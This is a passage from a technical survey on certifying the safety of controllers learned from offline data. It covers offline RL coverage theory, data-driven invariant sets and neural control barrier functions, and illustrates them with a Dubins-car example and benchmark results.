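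Discrete noise can make a coefficient impossible to estimate from the data, even when every feature is analytic. If a system contains the term d·sin(u) and the input is always π or −π, the term is always zero, so the data give no information about d. The same happens to a in the term a·sin(x) if discrete noise keeps x at π or −π.

Analyticity guarantees that the data contain some information, but the amount can still be too little to be useful in practice. For example, one could replace the sudden onset of slipping with a steep sigmoid, which is analytic. With a steepness of 50, the slipping term is only about 10⁻¹³ of its full size at a turn rate of 0.3, which is already more than three standard deviations from zero. The theorem's error bound would still be proportional to 1/√T, but its constant would be so large that no real dataset could make the estimate useful.

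### From a noisy recording to a proved safe set

For some systems, a single recording made with random inputs is enough to prove forward invariance without first choosing one model. Bisoffi and colleagues do this for linear systems with unknown matrices A and B and a disturbance that lies in a known set. They look for a linear controller that keeps the state in a chosen polyhedron for every allowed disturbance and every pair (A, B) that could have produced the noisy data. The true pair is among these, so the proof covers the true system.

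This search is a linear program, which computers can solve reliably, and it finds such a controller whenever one exists. More data can only rule out candidate matrices. Under mild conditions on the disturbance set, the candidates form a bounded set exactly when the recorded states and inputs satisfy the rank condition from Willems' lemma.

Bisoffi and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles that must stay close together without colliding. They drew both inputs uniformly between −5 and 5 at every step. With perfect knowledge of the model, a linear controller could tolerate disturbances of up to 0.0625 in each state variable. With 3,000 recorded steps, the method could prove safety for disturbances of up to 0.0575, or 92% of that maximum. With 600 steps, the figure was 0.0275, or 44%. The rank condition requires only five steps, so the rest of the data reduced the effect of the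 noise.

The proof relies heavily on linearity. When the gap is 0.7 too wide, one of the resulting controllers, based on 1,600 steps, applies inputs of about −102 and 115, more than 20 times the largest recorded input. The test imposed no input limits, although the method can include them. A real vehicle has limited force and nonlinear tyres, so these commands would be far outside the range in which the data support the model.

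Luppi, Bisoffi and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven design of safe control for polynomial systems*, extend the idea to systems whose equations are polynomials with unknown coefficients. They enclose all the coefficients that fit the data in an ellipsoid and look for a polynomial barrier and controller that work for the whole ellipsoid. To prove that an inequality holds at every state, they write a polynomial as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. The method needs measurements of the state and its rate of change, and a correct list of the terms that might appear in the equations.

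*Data-Efficient Control of Polynomial Systems via Physics-Guided Quadratic Constraints* (Ashoori, Aminzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reduces the data needed by adding approximate physical parameters with a known error bound. *TRUST* (2025) is software for designing safe controllers from a single trajectory. *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) goes beyond polynomials to systems built from differences of convex functions, and *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) gives probabilistic guarantees for polynomial systems with random noise. All four papers assume that the structure of the dynamics is known.

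The example car belongs to the polynomial class if one replaces its heading φ with two state variables, c = cos φ and s = sin φ. Its equations then become ṗ₁ = 0.6c, ṗ₂ = 0.6s, ċ = −su and ṡ = cu. A sum-of-squares program might still fail to find a useful barrier for it.

### From model error to a safety margin

A learned model can also support a proof if someone knows how wrong it might be. Let f̂ and ĝ be the learned versions of f and g, and suppose that the true rate of change ẋ differs from the model's prediction by at most ε. The true ḣ can then be lower than the predicted one by at most ‖∇h(x)‖ε. To make up for this, the control must satisfy

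∇h(x)·(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)) + ‖∇h(x)‖ε.

The last term is the safety margin. Luppi and colleagues derive the same requirement at the boundary of the safe set for a bounded disturbance. In discrete time, the Lipschitz constant of h, which limits how fast h can change between states, replaces the gradient.

The left-turn barrier for the example car leaves no room for such a margin, because on part of its boundary even full steering only just meets the barrier condition. Designing the barrier for a turn rate of 0.9 instead of 1 creates some room. At the head-on escape distance for this design, 0.55, full steering makes h rise by 0.043 per second. The gradient has length 1.09, so the barrier can tolerate a model error of about 0.039.

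This tolerance varies along the boundary and falls to zero where the car passes closest to the obstacle, because steering has no immediate effect on h there. A more specific error bound, in which only the speed and the steering gain are uncertain, avoids this problem. A car that is 5% faster than the model and responds 5% less to steering can still turn in a circle of radius 0.663. This circle fits inside the one of radius 0.67 used for the design, so the car avoids the obstacle from every state in the certified set.

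Random data works so well here because the equations are known. Under the noise assumed earlier, a single recording determines the steering gain to within about 0.8%, far better than the required 5%. Even at states the car never visited, the prediction error is at most the error in Θ, ‖Θ̂ − Θ‖, times the length of ψ(x, u).

A neural network that learns the dynamics without assuming a known form usually comes with an average prediction error on test transitions. This average cannot replace ε, which must bound the error at every state and control the proof covers. Suppose the model's error is 0.001 on 99.9% of transitions and 0.5 on the rest. The average is 0.0015, but the largest error is about 13 times what the wider barrier tolerates in the head-on case. If the test transitions also come from random steering, they contain almost no sustained turns, so the average barely reflects errors that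 appear only during such turns.

When the time step is short, a small error in the predicted next position can mean a large error in the predicted rate of change. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a position error of 0.0004 corresponds to an error of 0.04 units per second, enough to reach the tolerance. Small errors at every tested state bound the error between those states only under an assumption about how quickly the dynamics can change, such as the Lipschitz bounds in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025).

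## How much coverage offline learning needs

When engineers know the form of a car's equations, they can use recordings of gentle steering to predict how the car will behave in a full turn. But a learner that assumes no such form can judge a manoeuvre only from data that resembles it. The theory of offline reinforcement learning (RL) studies how much of this data the learner needs. In RL, a policy earns a reward at each step, and the learner looks for a policy with a high return, which is the expected total reward. Return can also measure safety. If a collision earns −1, everything else earns 0 and each attempt ends at the first collision, a policy's return is minus its collision probability.

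### Measuring coverage

Let d(x, u) be the share of its time that a target policy π spends in state x applying control u, and let μ(x, u) be the share of the dataset that consists of this pair. The concentrability coefficient of π is

C(π) = the largest value of d(x, u)/μ(x, u) over all x and u.

If the policy π spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, C is at least 100. If π uses a pair that the data can never contain, C is infinite. If the data was recorded with π itself, C = 1.

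The coefficient matters because a learner can only keep its errors small on average over the data, and the average squared error over the policy's own states and controls can be up to C times larger. Jiang and Xie (2025) use this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* to bound the error in estimating a policy's return. The bound is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of transitions, so a policy with a hundred times the C needs a hundred times the data for the same bound.

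With continuous controls, C can be infinite. For example, a policy that steers exactly fully left uses a single value of u, which uniform draws hit with probability zero. Grouping similar controls avoids this. Steering rates between 0.9 and 1 make up 5% of the example car's draws, so treating them as one control contributes a factor of only 20. Jiang and Xie describe another remedy for functions that are linear in known features, which requires the data to cover only the feature directions that the policy uses.

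Some theorems require all-policy coverage, meaning a small C for every policy the learner might consider, while others require only single-policy coverage, meaning a small C for one good policy. Suppose a system has one state and two controls, and 99.9% of the data uses the better control. C is then 1.001 for the policy that always chooses the better control, but 1,000 for the policy that always chooses the worse one. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses a similar example to criticise all-policy coverage, which can fail because of policies that nobody would want to use.

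Single-policy coverage can greatly reduce the data needed. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), the smallest achievable loss of return over H steps is proportional to √(H³/(nm)) if the data contains every state-control pair with probability at least m. Under single-policy coverage with S states, it is proportional to √(H³SC/n). With 100 states, C = 2 and m equal to one in a million, reaching the same loss takes about 5,000 times less data under single-policy coverage, ignoring constant factors.

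### A chain of correct choices

In a simple example, a machine starts at the beginning of a chain with H links. At each link, one of two controls moves it forward and the other sends it to a dead end, where it stays. Nobody knows in advance which control is correct at which link. If the machine chooses at random, it reaches the end with probability 2⁻ᴴ, which is about one in a thousand for 10 links and one in a million for 20. For 72 links, the number of time steps in the example car's hardest escape, the probability is about one in 5 × 10²¹.

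A policy that always advances spends 1/H of its time at the last link. The correct choice at that link makes up only 2⁻ᴴ/H of the random data, so C = 2ᴴ.

Favouring one control during recording would not reliably help, because the other one might be correct. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that uniform random control is the best choice in the worst case if engineers must fix the recording policy before they know anything about the system. Even then, finding a policy within ε of the best return takes at least on the order of

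A^min(S−1, H)/ε²

recordings, where A is the number of controls. A simple method that estimates the transition probabilities from uniformly random data comes close to this bound. The exponent stops growing once H exceeds the number of states, so long recordings are not a problem for very small systems. Starting from a policy that is already nearly optimal does not remove the exponential cost.

A recorder that adapts can do far better, because each dead end reveals the correct control for that link, which the recorder can use in the next attempt. It therefore gets through 20 links in at most 21 attempts.

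Restarting the machine at random links also works. If a simulator draws the link and the control uniformly, each of the 2H pairs has probability 1/(2H), while the good policy spends 1/H of its time on each correct pair. C is therefore 2 for any chain length. With 20 links, seeing every correct choice at least once takes 144 single-step recordings on average, compared with about a million full recordings from a fixed start.

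Xiao and colleagues point out that this kind of sampling is realistic only with a simulator. Engineers cannot easily place a real car in front of an obstacle at full speed thousands of times. Tayal and colleagues could use random starts because their car was simulated.

Uniform restarts also need a lot of data when the state has many variables, because the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of states. Dividing each state variable into 20 intervals gives 8,000 cells for the car, but 4 × 10¹⁵ for a drone with 12 state variables. In proofs that cover the state space with small balls, the number of balls grows in the same way.

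Restarts help only if the learning method can combine single transitions. Importance sampling, for example, does not combine them. It reweights whole recordings by how much more likely the target policy was to produce them than the policy that collected the data. If the data come from choosing uniformly between two controls and the target policy always chooses the same one, a matching recording of H steps has weight 2ᴴ. Jiang and Xie note that the weight is this large even for a system with only one state, which could be learned fully from a modest number of transitions. Methods based on value functions avoid the problem because they treat all visits to a state alike, regardless of what came before.

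### When good coverage is not enough

A value function Q(x, u) gives the expected return after applying u in state x and acting optimally from then on. In a large state space, the learner has to pick Q from a limited class of functions, such as those a particular neural network can represent. This class satisfies realizability if it contains the true Q. In ordinary supervised learning, good coverage is enough when the equivalent condition holds. It may not be enough in value learning, which fits each new estimate to targets computed from the previous one, because a class that contains the true Q may still be unable to represent those targets.

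A stronger condition, Bellman completeness, rules this out. It requires that one such update turns any function in the class into another function in the class. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with completeness and all-policy coverage, a standard method called fitted Q-iteration needs about

C ln|F| / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

transitions. Here |F| is the number of functions in the class, ε is the loss of return as a fraction of the largest possible return, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so that roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps count. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states. However, adding functions to a class can destroy completeness, so a larger network does not necessarily satisfy the condition better than a small one.

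Chen and Jiang conjectured that coverage and realizability alone are not enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved this with a family of problems in which C is at most 16 for every policy and the learner chooses between only two candidate functions. The number of samples any algorithm needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large. These problems are hard because the data includes states that no policy can reach (over-coverage), which creates misleading correlations with the reachable states. Uniform restarts in a simulator can produce such unreachable states. Foster and colleagues also proved a slightly weaker bound for data collected by running policies.

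Recording whole trajectories doesn't solve the problem in general. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct cases where all the data consists of complete trajectories from one policy and C grows only polynomially with H, but estimating another policy's return takes exponentially many trajectories. Trajectories do help if every policy's value function is linear in known features. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk and Weisz, 2024) proves that, under this assumption and all-policy coverage, a polynomial number of trajectories is enough to find a near-optimal policy. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) gives a matching result for estimating returns.

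Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, show that realizability and completeness together are not enough if the data covers only a good policy. In their example, the first of two controls leads to a random state in a large group A and the second to a random state in a large group B, or the other way round. All these states have the same value. Each group leads to its own final state. In B's final state, the data shows which control earns the reward. In A's final state, one of two controls earns the reward, but the data contains neither, so the learner should aim for B.

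Learning which control leads to B is the hard part, because the transitions record each step separately. The learner can connect the first control to a final state only if the same intermediate state appears in two samples, which takes about √S samples. The first reward also differs slightly between the two controls, but detecting a difference of Δ takes about 1/Δ² samples. Liu and colleagues extend the lower bound to whole trajectories with a longer version of the problem.

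These are worst cases, built from states that look alike but lead to different places. The example car is far from this worst case because nearby states have similar futures. Still, the results rule out a general theorem that derives a performance guarantee from a coverage figure without further assumptions about the functions or the system. One such assumption is that the class of dynamics models contains the true dynamics. Chen and Jiang prove that all-policy coverage is then enough, with no completeness condition.

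### What pessimism achieves

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the data contains 1,000 trials of one control, with an average reward of 0.8, and two trials of another, with an average of 1. A learner that compares averages picks the second control, despite having only two trials of it. A pessimistic learner compares lower confidence bounds instead. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the mean reward of about 0.76 for the first control and 0.04 for the second, so the pessimistic learner picks the first.

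Suppose the learner chooses the policy with the highest lower bound on its return. If the lower bounds are valid, the chosen policy's true return is at least as high as the lower bound of any other policy. Its return therefore falls short of a comparison policy's by at most the uncertainty about the comparison policy, however wrong the learner's estimates of other policies are. For problems with many steps, Jiang and Xie show that this shortfall is proportional to √(C/n), where C now refers only to the comparison policy. That policy need not be optimal, but the data must cover it. The proof assumes realizability for every candidate policy and completeness for the comparison policy.

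Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyse a pessimistic algorithm for finite state spaces. Ignoring factors that depend on the horizon, its loss shrinks like √(SC/n) on most data, but like S/n on data that comes almost entirely from an optimal policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that any method needs on the order of SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples in the worst case, and that pessimistic value iteration matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

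Pessimism cannot replace missing data. In the chain example, random control from a fixed start gives C = 2ᴴ even for the one good policy, so the pessimistic guarantee still requires exponentially many recordings. Xiao and colleagues find that, in the worst case, a pessimistic method needs essentially as much data as the simple method that estimates the transition probabilities and treats them as correct.

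### Experiments with random data

*D4RL* (2020), a collection of datasets for offline RL, includes recordings of simulated robots controlled by a random policy, which is an untrained neural network. The paper compares nine offline methods trained on these recordings with an online policy, which learned by trial and error in the simulator. The table shows the best offline score for each robot. The random policy's scores come from *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026). The last column places the best offline score on a scale from the random policy (0%) to the online policy (100%).

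| Robot | Random policy | Best offline method | Online training | Position on scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −280 | 4,115 | 12,135 | 35% |
| Hopper | −20 | 376 | 3,234 | 12% |
| Walker2d | 2 | 336 | 4,592 | 7% |

The chain example suggests a reason for the differences. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls over, which happens quickly under random control, so the data contains very little walking or hopping. HalfCheetah episodes continue whatever the robot does.

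Two years later, *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) replaced random control with deliberate exploration. Agents first collected varied data without being given a task. The researchers then added a task's rewards to the data and trained policies offline. With this data, ordinary RL algorithms matched or outperformed methods designed for offline learning. The gain came from better coverage, since the agents had collected the data without any information about the later tasks.

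*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) calls the random D4RL datasets the most challenging of the six types it tests. *Expert or not?* (2025) measures how far each dataset's behaviour policy is from a random one, accounting for the value of its actions. Across the D4RL robot tasks, this distance correlates strongly with the performance of several offline algorithms. It is hard to conclude from this that randomness itself hurts performance, because datasets from better policies also cover the states that a good policy visits.

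In scheduling, random data works much better. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) compares an offline method trained on random solutions to scheduling problems with the same method trained on solutions from heuristic rules mixed with some random choices. With a random component of 0.1, the mixed data had the lowest coverage and led to significantly worse performance than purely random data (p = 0.006). With a component of 0.2, the gaps in coverage and performance were both smaller (p = 0.054 for performance). The comparison did not hold everything else constant. Some of the mixed datasets, for example, contained more trajectories. The result still fits the theory, because a scheduler can usually finish a valid schedule after a poor choice, so random choices rarely lead to a dead end.

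### Why safety needs rarer data

A car that takes one wrong step at the boundary of the viability kernel will crash whatever it does next, while a robot that loses a little reward through one clumsy step can make up for it later. The transitions near this boundary therefore matter most, and random control produces few of them. Only about 115 of the example car's roughly 240,000 transitions inside the box have the car so close to the boundary that driving straight for one more step makes a crash inevitable. Only about six of those 115 have a steering rate within 0.1 of the full turn that the car needs.

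A guarantee about return also applies only on average over the starting states. If the return is minus the collision probability, a loss of at most 0.01 means that the learned policy crashes at most one percentage point more often on average than the comparison policy. It could still crash every time from 1% of the starting states. The loss usually shrinks with the inverse square root of the amount of data, so reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes 10,000 times as many transitions. Even then, the guarantee does not establish forward invariance.

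Pessimism can also make a system less safe near the boundary, because it favours controls that the data covers well. Suppose the data comes from a cautious driver who never needed to turn sharply. If the deployed car ends up close to an obstacle, pessimism favours the familiar gentle turn, even though only a sharp turn would avoid a crash.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) deliberately reduces coverage of the constraint boundary to test FOCAL, a method that learns from recorded violations which states and controls are feasible. Fewer than 3% of trajectories in the benchmark datasets are free of violations, too few to train on alone, so the researchers retrained FOCAL on the 20% of trajectories with the lowest total cost for each task. It stayed within the permitted cost on every task they evaluated, but generally earned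 less reward than with the full data. The retained trajectories still included some violations. The benchmark also permits a certain total cost per episode, so a policy can pass this test and still violate the constraint occasionally.

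## Training a barrier from labelled data and penalising unfamiliar states

The most direct way to learn a barrier from recordings is to label the recorded states as safe or unsafe and train a neural network h to be positive on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones. An extra term in the training loss penalises violations of the barrier condition. This method needs no rewards or returns, but the barrier candidate can fail if the labels are wrong or if the system reaches states unlike those in the data.

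### The standard losses

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, use three loss terms that most of these methods share. If [z]₊ stands for the larger of z and 0, the terms are

- [a − h(x)]₊ for each safe state x,
- [a + h(x)]₊ for each unsafe state x,
- [b − ḣ(x, u) − γh(x)]₊ for each recorded pair of a safe state x and a control u.

Here a and b are small positive margins. The two sign terms are zero when h is at least a on the safe states and at most −a on the unsafe ones. The derivative term is zero when every recorded control satisfies the barrier condition by a margin of at least b. Training minimises a weighted sum of the three averages. Computing ḣ requires f and g, which other networks can learn from the same recordings.

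*Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) applies the derivative term only to transitions that end in a safe state. For transitions from a safe state to an unsafe one, it reverses the term to [b + ḣ(x, u) + γh(x)]₊, so that the recorded control violates the barrier condition and a filter would reject that control. It also penalises the difference between h(x) and h(x⁺), which makes h smoother.

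The derivative term is poorly suited to random data because it applies to whichever control was recorded, while a CBF needs only one suitable control at each state. When the example car is 0.8 from the obstacle's centre and heading straight for it, the left-turn barrier with γ = 1 requires a steering rate of at least 0.58. About 79% of uniform draws are lower, and the derivative term penalises this valid barrier for each of them.

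The term is zero at every state only if h satisfies the condition for every admissible steering rate. The car could then never reach the obstacle from a state with positive h, however it steered. No barrier with a non-empty safe set achieves this, because the car can drive into the obstacle from anywhere.

Castañeda and colleagues apply the derivative term to all recorded controls so that the filter permits as many controls as possible. This is reasonable because their data contains only safe demonstrations. Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, consider this a mistake when several controllers produced the data, because the least safe recorded control then determines the barrier. They train an additional actor network to find the control that raises h the most, and apply the derivative term only to that control. In their simulations, their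 method did better than the standard one when the data came from controllers with randomised parameters. Tayal and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which fitting h to the average recorded next state makes the safe set too small.

### Why the labels are the weak point

The obvious labelling rule marks only states inside the obstacle as unsafe, so it mislabels states outside the obstacle from which a crash is inevitable. For example, a car heading straight at the obstacle from 0.4 away from its centre cannot avoid crashing within 0.35 seconds, but the rule labels this state safe.

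Suppose that after training, h is 0.2 at this state and −0.2 inside the obstacle. If the car satisfied the barrier condition with γ = 1 throughout, h would still be at least 0.14 after 0.35 seconds. But by then the car is in the obstacle, where h is −0.2, so every possible path violates the condition somewhere. Therefore, at some state no admissible control satisfies the condition, and h is not a CBF.

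The training loss may not reveal this problem. In a recording of a head-on collision, the car enters the obstacle between two samples 0.006 units apart. Suppose h stays at 0.2 up to the last sample outside the obstacle and then drops to −0.2. Both sign terms are zero, and so is the derivative term, because it leaves out the one transition on which h drops. The smoothness penalty barely changes, since only about 145 of the 240,000 transitions cross the obstacle's edge. With this barrier, the safety filter would let the car drive straight ahead until the last hundredth of a second, when no steering rate can prevent the collision.

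Correct labels would separate the viability kernel from all other states. For the example car, the escape condition gives these labels. In general, labelling requires knowing the backward reachable set of the failure set, which contains all the states from which the system cannot avoid failure (Yang, 2025, *Training Safety Control Filters Using High-dimensional and Un-labeled Data*). Knowing this set would already solve most of the problem.

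The simple rule is correct for some systems. For example, one of Tabbara and Sibai's test robots can stop at any moment, so every state outside the obstacle is safe. They used the same rule for Swimmer and Hopper, two simulated robots from a standard benchmark, which must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. For these two robots, it is only an assumption that every state below the limit is safe.

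Tabbara and Sibai also tried a stricter rule, which gave safe labels only to states from trajectories that never broke the limit. This left 135 of 1,686 trajectories for Swimmer and 130 of 2,240 for Hopper. For each episode, they divided the number of time steps above the limit by a permitted 20. For Swimmer, this ratio averaged 1.49 without a filter, 1.46 with a filter trained on the strict labels, and 0.59 with one trained on the simple labels. They conclude that the benefit of more data outweighs the harm from a few wrong labels.

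This probably does not apply to the example car. The simple rule would mislabel only about 2% of the states outside the obstacle, but those are the states that a filter has to keep the car away from. The strict rule would lose far less of the car's data, since roughly nine in ten recordings contain no collision. It would also be almost correct, because only the states in the last 0.72 seconds of a collision-free recording lack a long enough witness. Engineers could drop the labels of those states. The states just before a collision would then have no label.

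### Spreading a few labels to the rest of the data

Yu and colleagues start from this position. They label collision states as unsafe and collision-free trajectories as safe, and leave the last nine steps before each collision (1.8 seconds in their simulations) unlabelled. The example car's steps last 0.01 seconds, so the unlabelled stretch would need at least 72 steps to cover every state from which the car cannot avoid a collision.

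Their method labels these states during training. A state outside the failure set is safe if some control leads from it to a safe state. For each unlabelled state, the actor proposes its safest control and the equations of motion give the next state. The method labels the original state safe if h is positive at the next state and the next state resembles the labelled data, and unsafe otherwise.

To test for resemblance, Yu and colleagues train two classifiers to tell safe from unsafe states, one with a low threshold and one with a high one. A next state passes only if both classifiers accept it. Without this test, h might be positive at the next state merely because the network had no data there. Unfamiliar next states therefore lead to unsafe labels, which is the more cautious error. But if h is too high at a familiar state, the error can still spread to the states before it. Partly for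 this reason, labelling starts only after 200 of the 2,000 training iterations.

Their loss has no margins, so it is also zero if h is zero everywhere. During training, h sometimes shrank towards zero while still violating the conditions. Yu and colleagues prevent this by dividing h by its average over a fixed sample of safe states. In simulation, this stabilised training for a Dubins car and a bicycle model, while training for a simpler vehicle did not need it.

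Another test used a wheeled robot moving among pedestrians. The data came from 40 minutes of manual driving, including about 25 minutes of deliberate failures. The robot succeeded in 28 of 30 runs with the new method and 14 of 30 with a barrier trained with the standard losses. It succeeded in 26 with the best conventional navigation software, but a difference of two runs could easily be chance. All the failures of the new method involved pedestrians who moved in ways the training data did not contain.

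### Inferring labels from experts

Sometimes nobody can specify the failure set, but an expert can demonstrate how to avoid it. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use such demonstrations to produce labels. They assume the expert would follow a known reference controller if safety did not matter. A region is probably unsafe if the reference controller would drive through it but the expert goes around it.

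A constraint network learns this difference in rounds. In each round, a simulated learner follows the reference controller but avoids the states the network currently marks as unsafe. The network then trains to output 1 on the states the learner visited and −1 on the states the expert visited. After the last round, Yang and Sibai simulate new trajectories with the reference controller, label their states with the network, and train a barrier on them with the three standard losses. According to a theorem they cite, an ideal version of this procedure finds exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable.

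One of their tests uses a Dubins car with a speed of 1, steering rates between −1 and 1, and a square obstacle with side length 2. With labels inferred from 100 expert trajectories, the car collided in 1.8% of runs, compared with 0.3% for a barrier trained on true labels. It collided in 69.3% of runs with a method by Lindemann, Robey and colleagues that treats the edge of the expert data as unsafe. That method can come with a proof if the data is dense enough and the functions are smooth enough. Inferred labels did much worse on a simulated quadrotor, which collided in 17.1% of runs, compared with 1.5% for true labels.

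Yang and Sibai also compared two sources of training data for the barrier, using a robot that can move in any direction. Training on trajectories from the unfiltered reference controller led to no collisions and a success rate of 80.6%. Training on trajectories collected from the learner over all the rounds led to collisions in 2.2% of runs and a success rate of 78.6%. The difference in success rate is within the variation between runs. They suggest the collisions probably occurred because the constraint network was still inaccurate in the early rounds, so the learner visited different states from those reached under the final filter. Trajectories from the last rounds alone would also have been unsuitable, because a learner that avoids danger well visits few unsafe states.

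The labels depend heavily on the threshold above which a state counts as unsafe, and Yang and Sibai used values between 0.3 and 0.6 for different systems. The network also marks regions as unsafe if the experts had no reason to go there. In one test, it marked everything far from the obstacle as unsafe because the demonstrations all passed close by.

This method needs the equations of motion and simulates new trajectories in every round, so it is not offline. Recordings with random steering also cannot replace the expert, because randomly steered trajectories have no goal and run into the obstacle that an expert would avoid.

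### Why the barrier is unreliable away from the data

Even with perfect labels, the losses constrain h only at the recorded states. Elsewhere, its values depend on how the network extrapolates. A safety filter makes this worse because it changes the controls and so, as Tabbara and Sibai point out, takes the system along paths that the behaviour policy did not take. Engineers with a simulator can record these new paths, label them and retrain until the filter stops producing unfamiliar states, but engineers with only a fixed dataset cannot.

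In the version of the example car with a lagging turn rate, the car reaches turn rates more than 11 standard deviations from the centre of the data when the filter holds a full left turn to avoid the obstacle. If h is too high there, the filter may relax the turn too early.

Two methods are designed to keep h low at unfamiliar states. Both draw random controls at the recorded states and use a model to predict the states those controls would lead to. No vehicle carries out these controls, so they add no new measurements.

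### Marking the results of unlikely controls as unsafe

Castañeda and colleagues assume that the dataset contains only safe demonstrations, with no state from which failure is already unavoidable, so they need another source of unsafe examples. They first train a behaviour-cloning model, which estimates how likely the behaviour policy was to choose each control at each state. During barrier training, they draw random controls at every recorded state. If the model gives a control a probability density below a chosen threshold, they predict the next state and use it as an unsafe example. They train the barrier with the three standard losses and call the result an in-distribution barrier function. They predict only one step ahead because examples close to the data are better for training.

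In one simulation, a round robot moved around a square obstacle in a room, and the method had only overhead camera images. The data consisted of 5,000 two-second trajectories with a new random velocity command every 0.02 seconds. The researchers kept only trajectories in which the robot neither hit the obstacle nor left the room. With a reference controller that drove straight towards a goal, the robot spent 46.7% of the time in collision or outside the room. Adding the filter reduced this to 0.3%. In a driving simulation with data from a human driver, the filter reduced the time in collision from 81.0% to 1.6%.

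A simpler filter, which directly rejected controls that the behaviour-cloning model found unlikely, reached 2.5% and 8.8% at its strictest setting, but it changed the commands considerably more. Unlike this filter, the barrier accounts for what happens after the next control, which matters because a control that is common in the data can still lead to a state from which only uncommon controls are possible. Castañeda and colleagues do not guarantee that the system will stay close to the data, because training encourages the barrier condition only at separate points.

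Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. When states have few dimensions and the recordings are dense, many of the supposedly unsafe examples lie beside recorded safe states, so the network has to separate nearly identical states. Yang and Sibai observed this with a pendulum, and Tabbara and Sibai with a robot moving in a plane. In the robot test, a simple goal-seeking controller collided in all 500 runs with this filter, compared with 90.4% of runs without a filter. The method worked better with camera images, which spread the trajectories further apart.

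### Lowering the barrier after imagined controls

Tabbara and Sibai's alternative, the conservative control barrier function, lowers h at the imagined next states without labelling them unsafe. At each of the N safe states x, they collect a set V of controls, which contains several uniform random draws and the recorded control. A model predicts the state x⁺ᵥ that each control v leads to. They then add the penalty

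(w/N) Σₓ τ ln Σᵥ exp(h(x⁺ᵥ)/τ)

to the losses, where w is a weight. The expression after w/N is a soft maximum of h over the imagined next states, and the temperature τ controls how soft it is. Suppose three imagined states have the values 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. With τ = 0.1, the soft maximum is 0.31, and 88% of the downward pressure falls on the highest value. With τ = 0.7, which Tabbara and Sibai used for some tasks, only 45% does.

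The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic offline RL method that adds a similar penalty to the usual loss for a value function Q. The penalty lowers Q for sampled controls. If the penalty's weight is large enough and the sampled controls lie within the support of the behaviour policy, the learned Q never exceeds the true value.

In both methods, the soft maximum comes from an adversary that picks the controls with the highest values but is penalised for departing from a uniform choice. Tabbara and Sibai leave a formal treatment of the connection to future work. The lower-bound guarantee for Q does not automatically extend to h. A given policy has one true Q, but many functions can be valid barriers for the same system, so it is unclear which one h should stay below.

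A common form of conservative Q-learning also subtracts the value of the recorded control. For a barrier, this would mean subtracting h(x⁺) from the soft maximum, where x⁺ is the recorded next state. Training could then reduce the penalty by raising h at recorded states instead of lowering it at imagined ones. The conservative barrier prevents this by treating the subtracted value as a constant when computing gradients (detaching it). This has the same effect on training as omitting the value, as in the formula above. The losses for the labels and the barrier condition then mainly determine h on the data. In tests with camera images, the robot collided in 1.3% of runs on average when the term was detached and in 46.7% when it was not.

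Random recordings are a further reason to detach the term. The recorded control at a safe state may have driven the car into the obstacle, and raising h at the next state would then work against that state's label.

### Experiments with conservative barriers

The camera test used 3,000 trajectories of a robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle. A hand-designed barrier had filtered the controls during recording, and the obstacle's size varied. Tabbara and Sibai combined each filter with three controllers: one that heads for the goal, one that imitates all the data, and one that imitates only the safe trajectories. Each table entry gives the share of 50 runs in which the robot reached the goal, then the share in which it collided.

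| Controller | No filter | Standard losses | Conservative | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal | 100% / 96% | 34% / 20% | 58% / 4% | 94% / 80% |
| Imitates all data | 98% / 36% | 68% / 6% | 86% / 0% | 96% / 14% |
| Imitates safe data | 92% / 22% | 78% / 16% | 94% / 0% | 98% / 10% |

The conservative filter prevented nearly all collisions, and more runs reached the goal than with the standard losses. When the same robot was given its exact position instead of images, both the standard and conservative filters prevented every collision. The penalty made no visible difference in this easier task.

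For Swimmer and Hopper, the data came from a public benchmark, and the table shows average costs and rewards over five controllers. A cost below 1 counts as safe in this benchmark.

| Robot | Measure | No filter | Standard losses | Conservative | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Cost | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 5.10 |
| Swimmer | Reward | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Hopper | Cost | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.18 |
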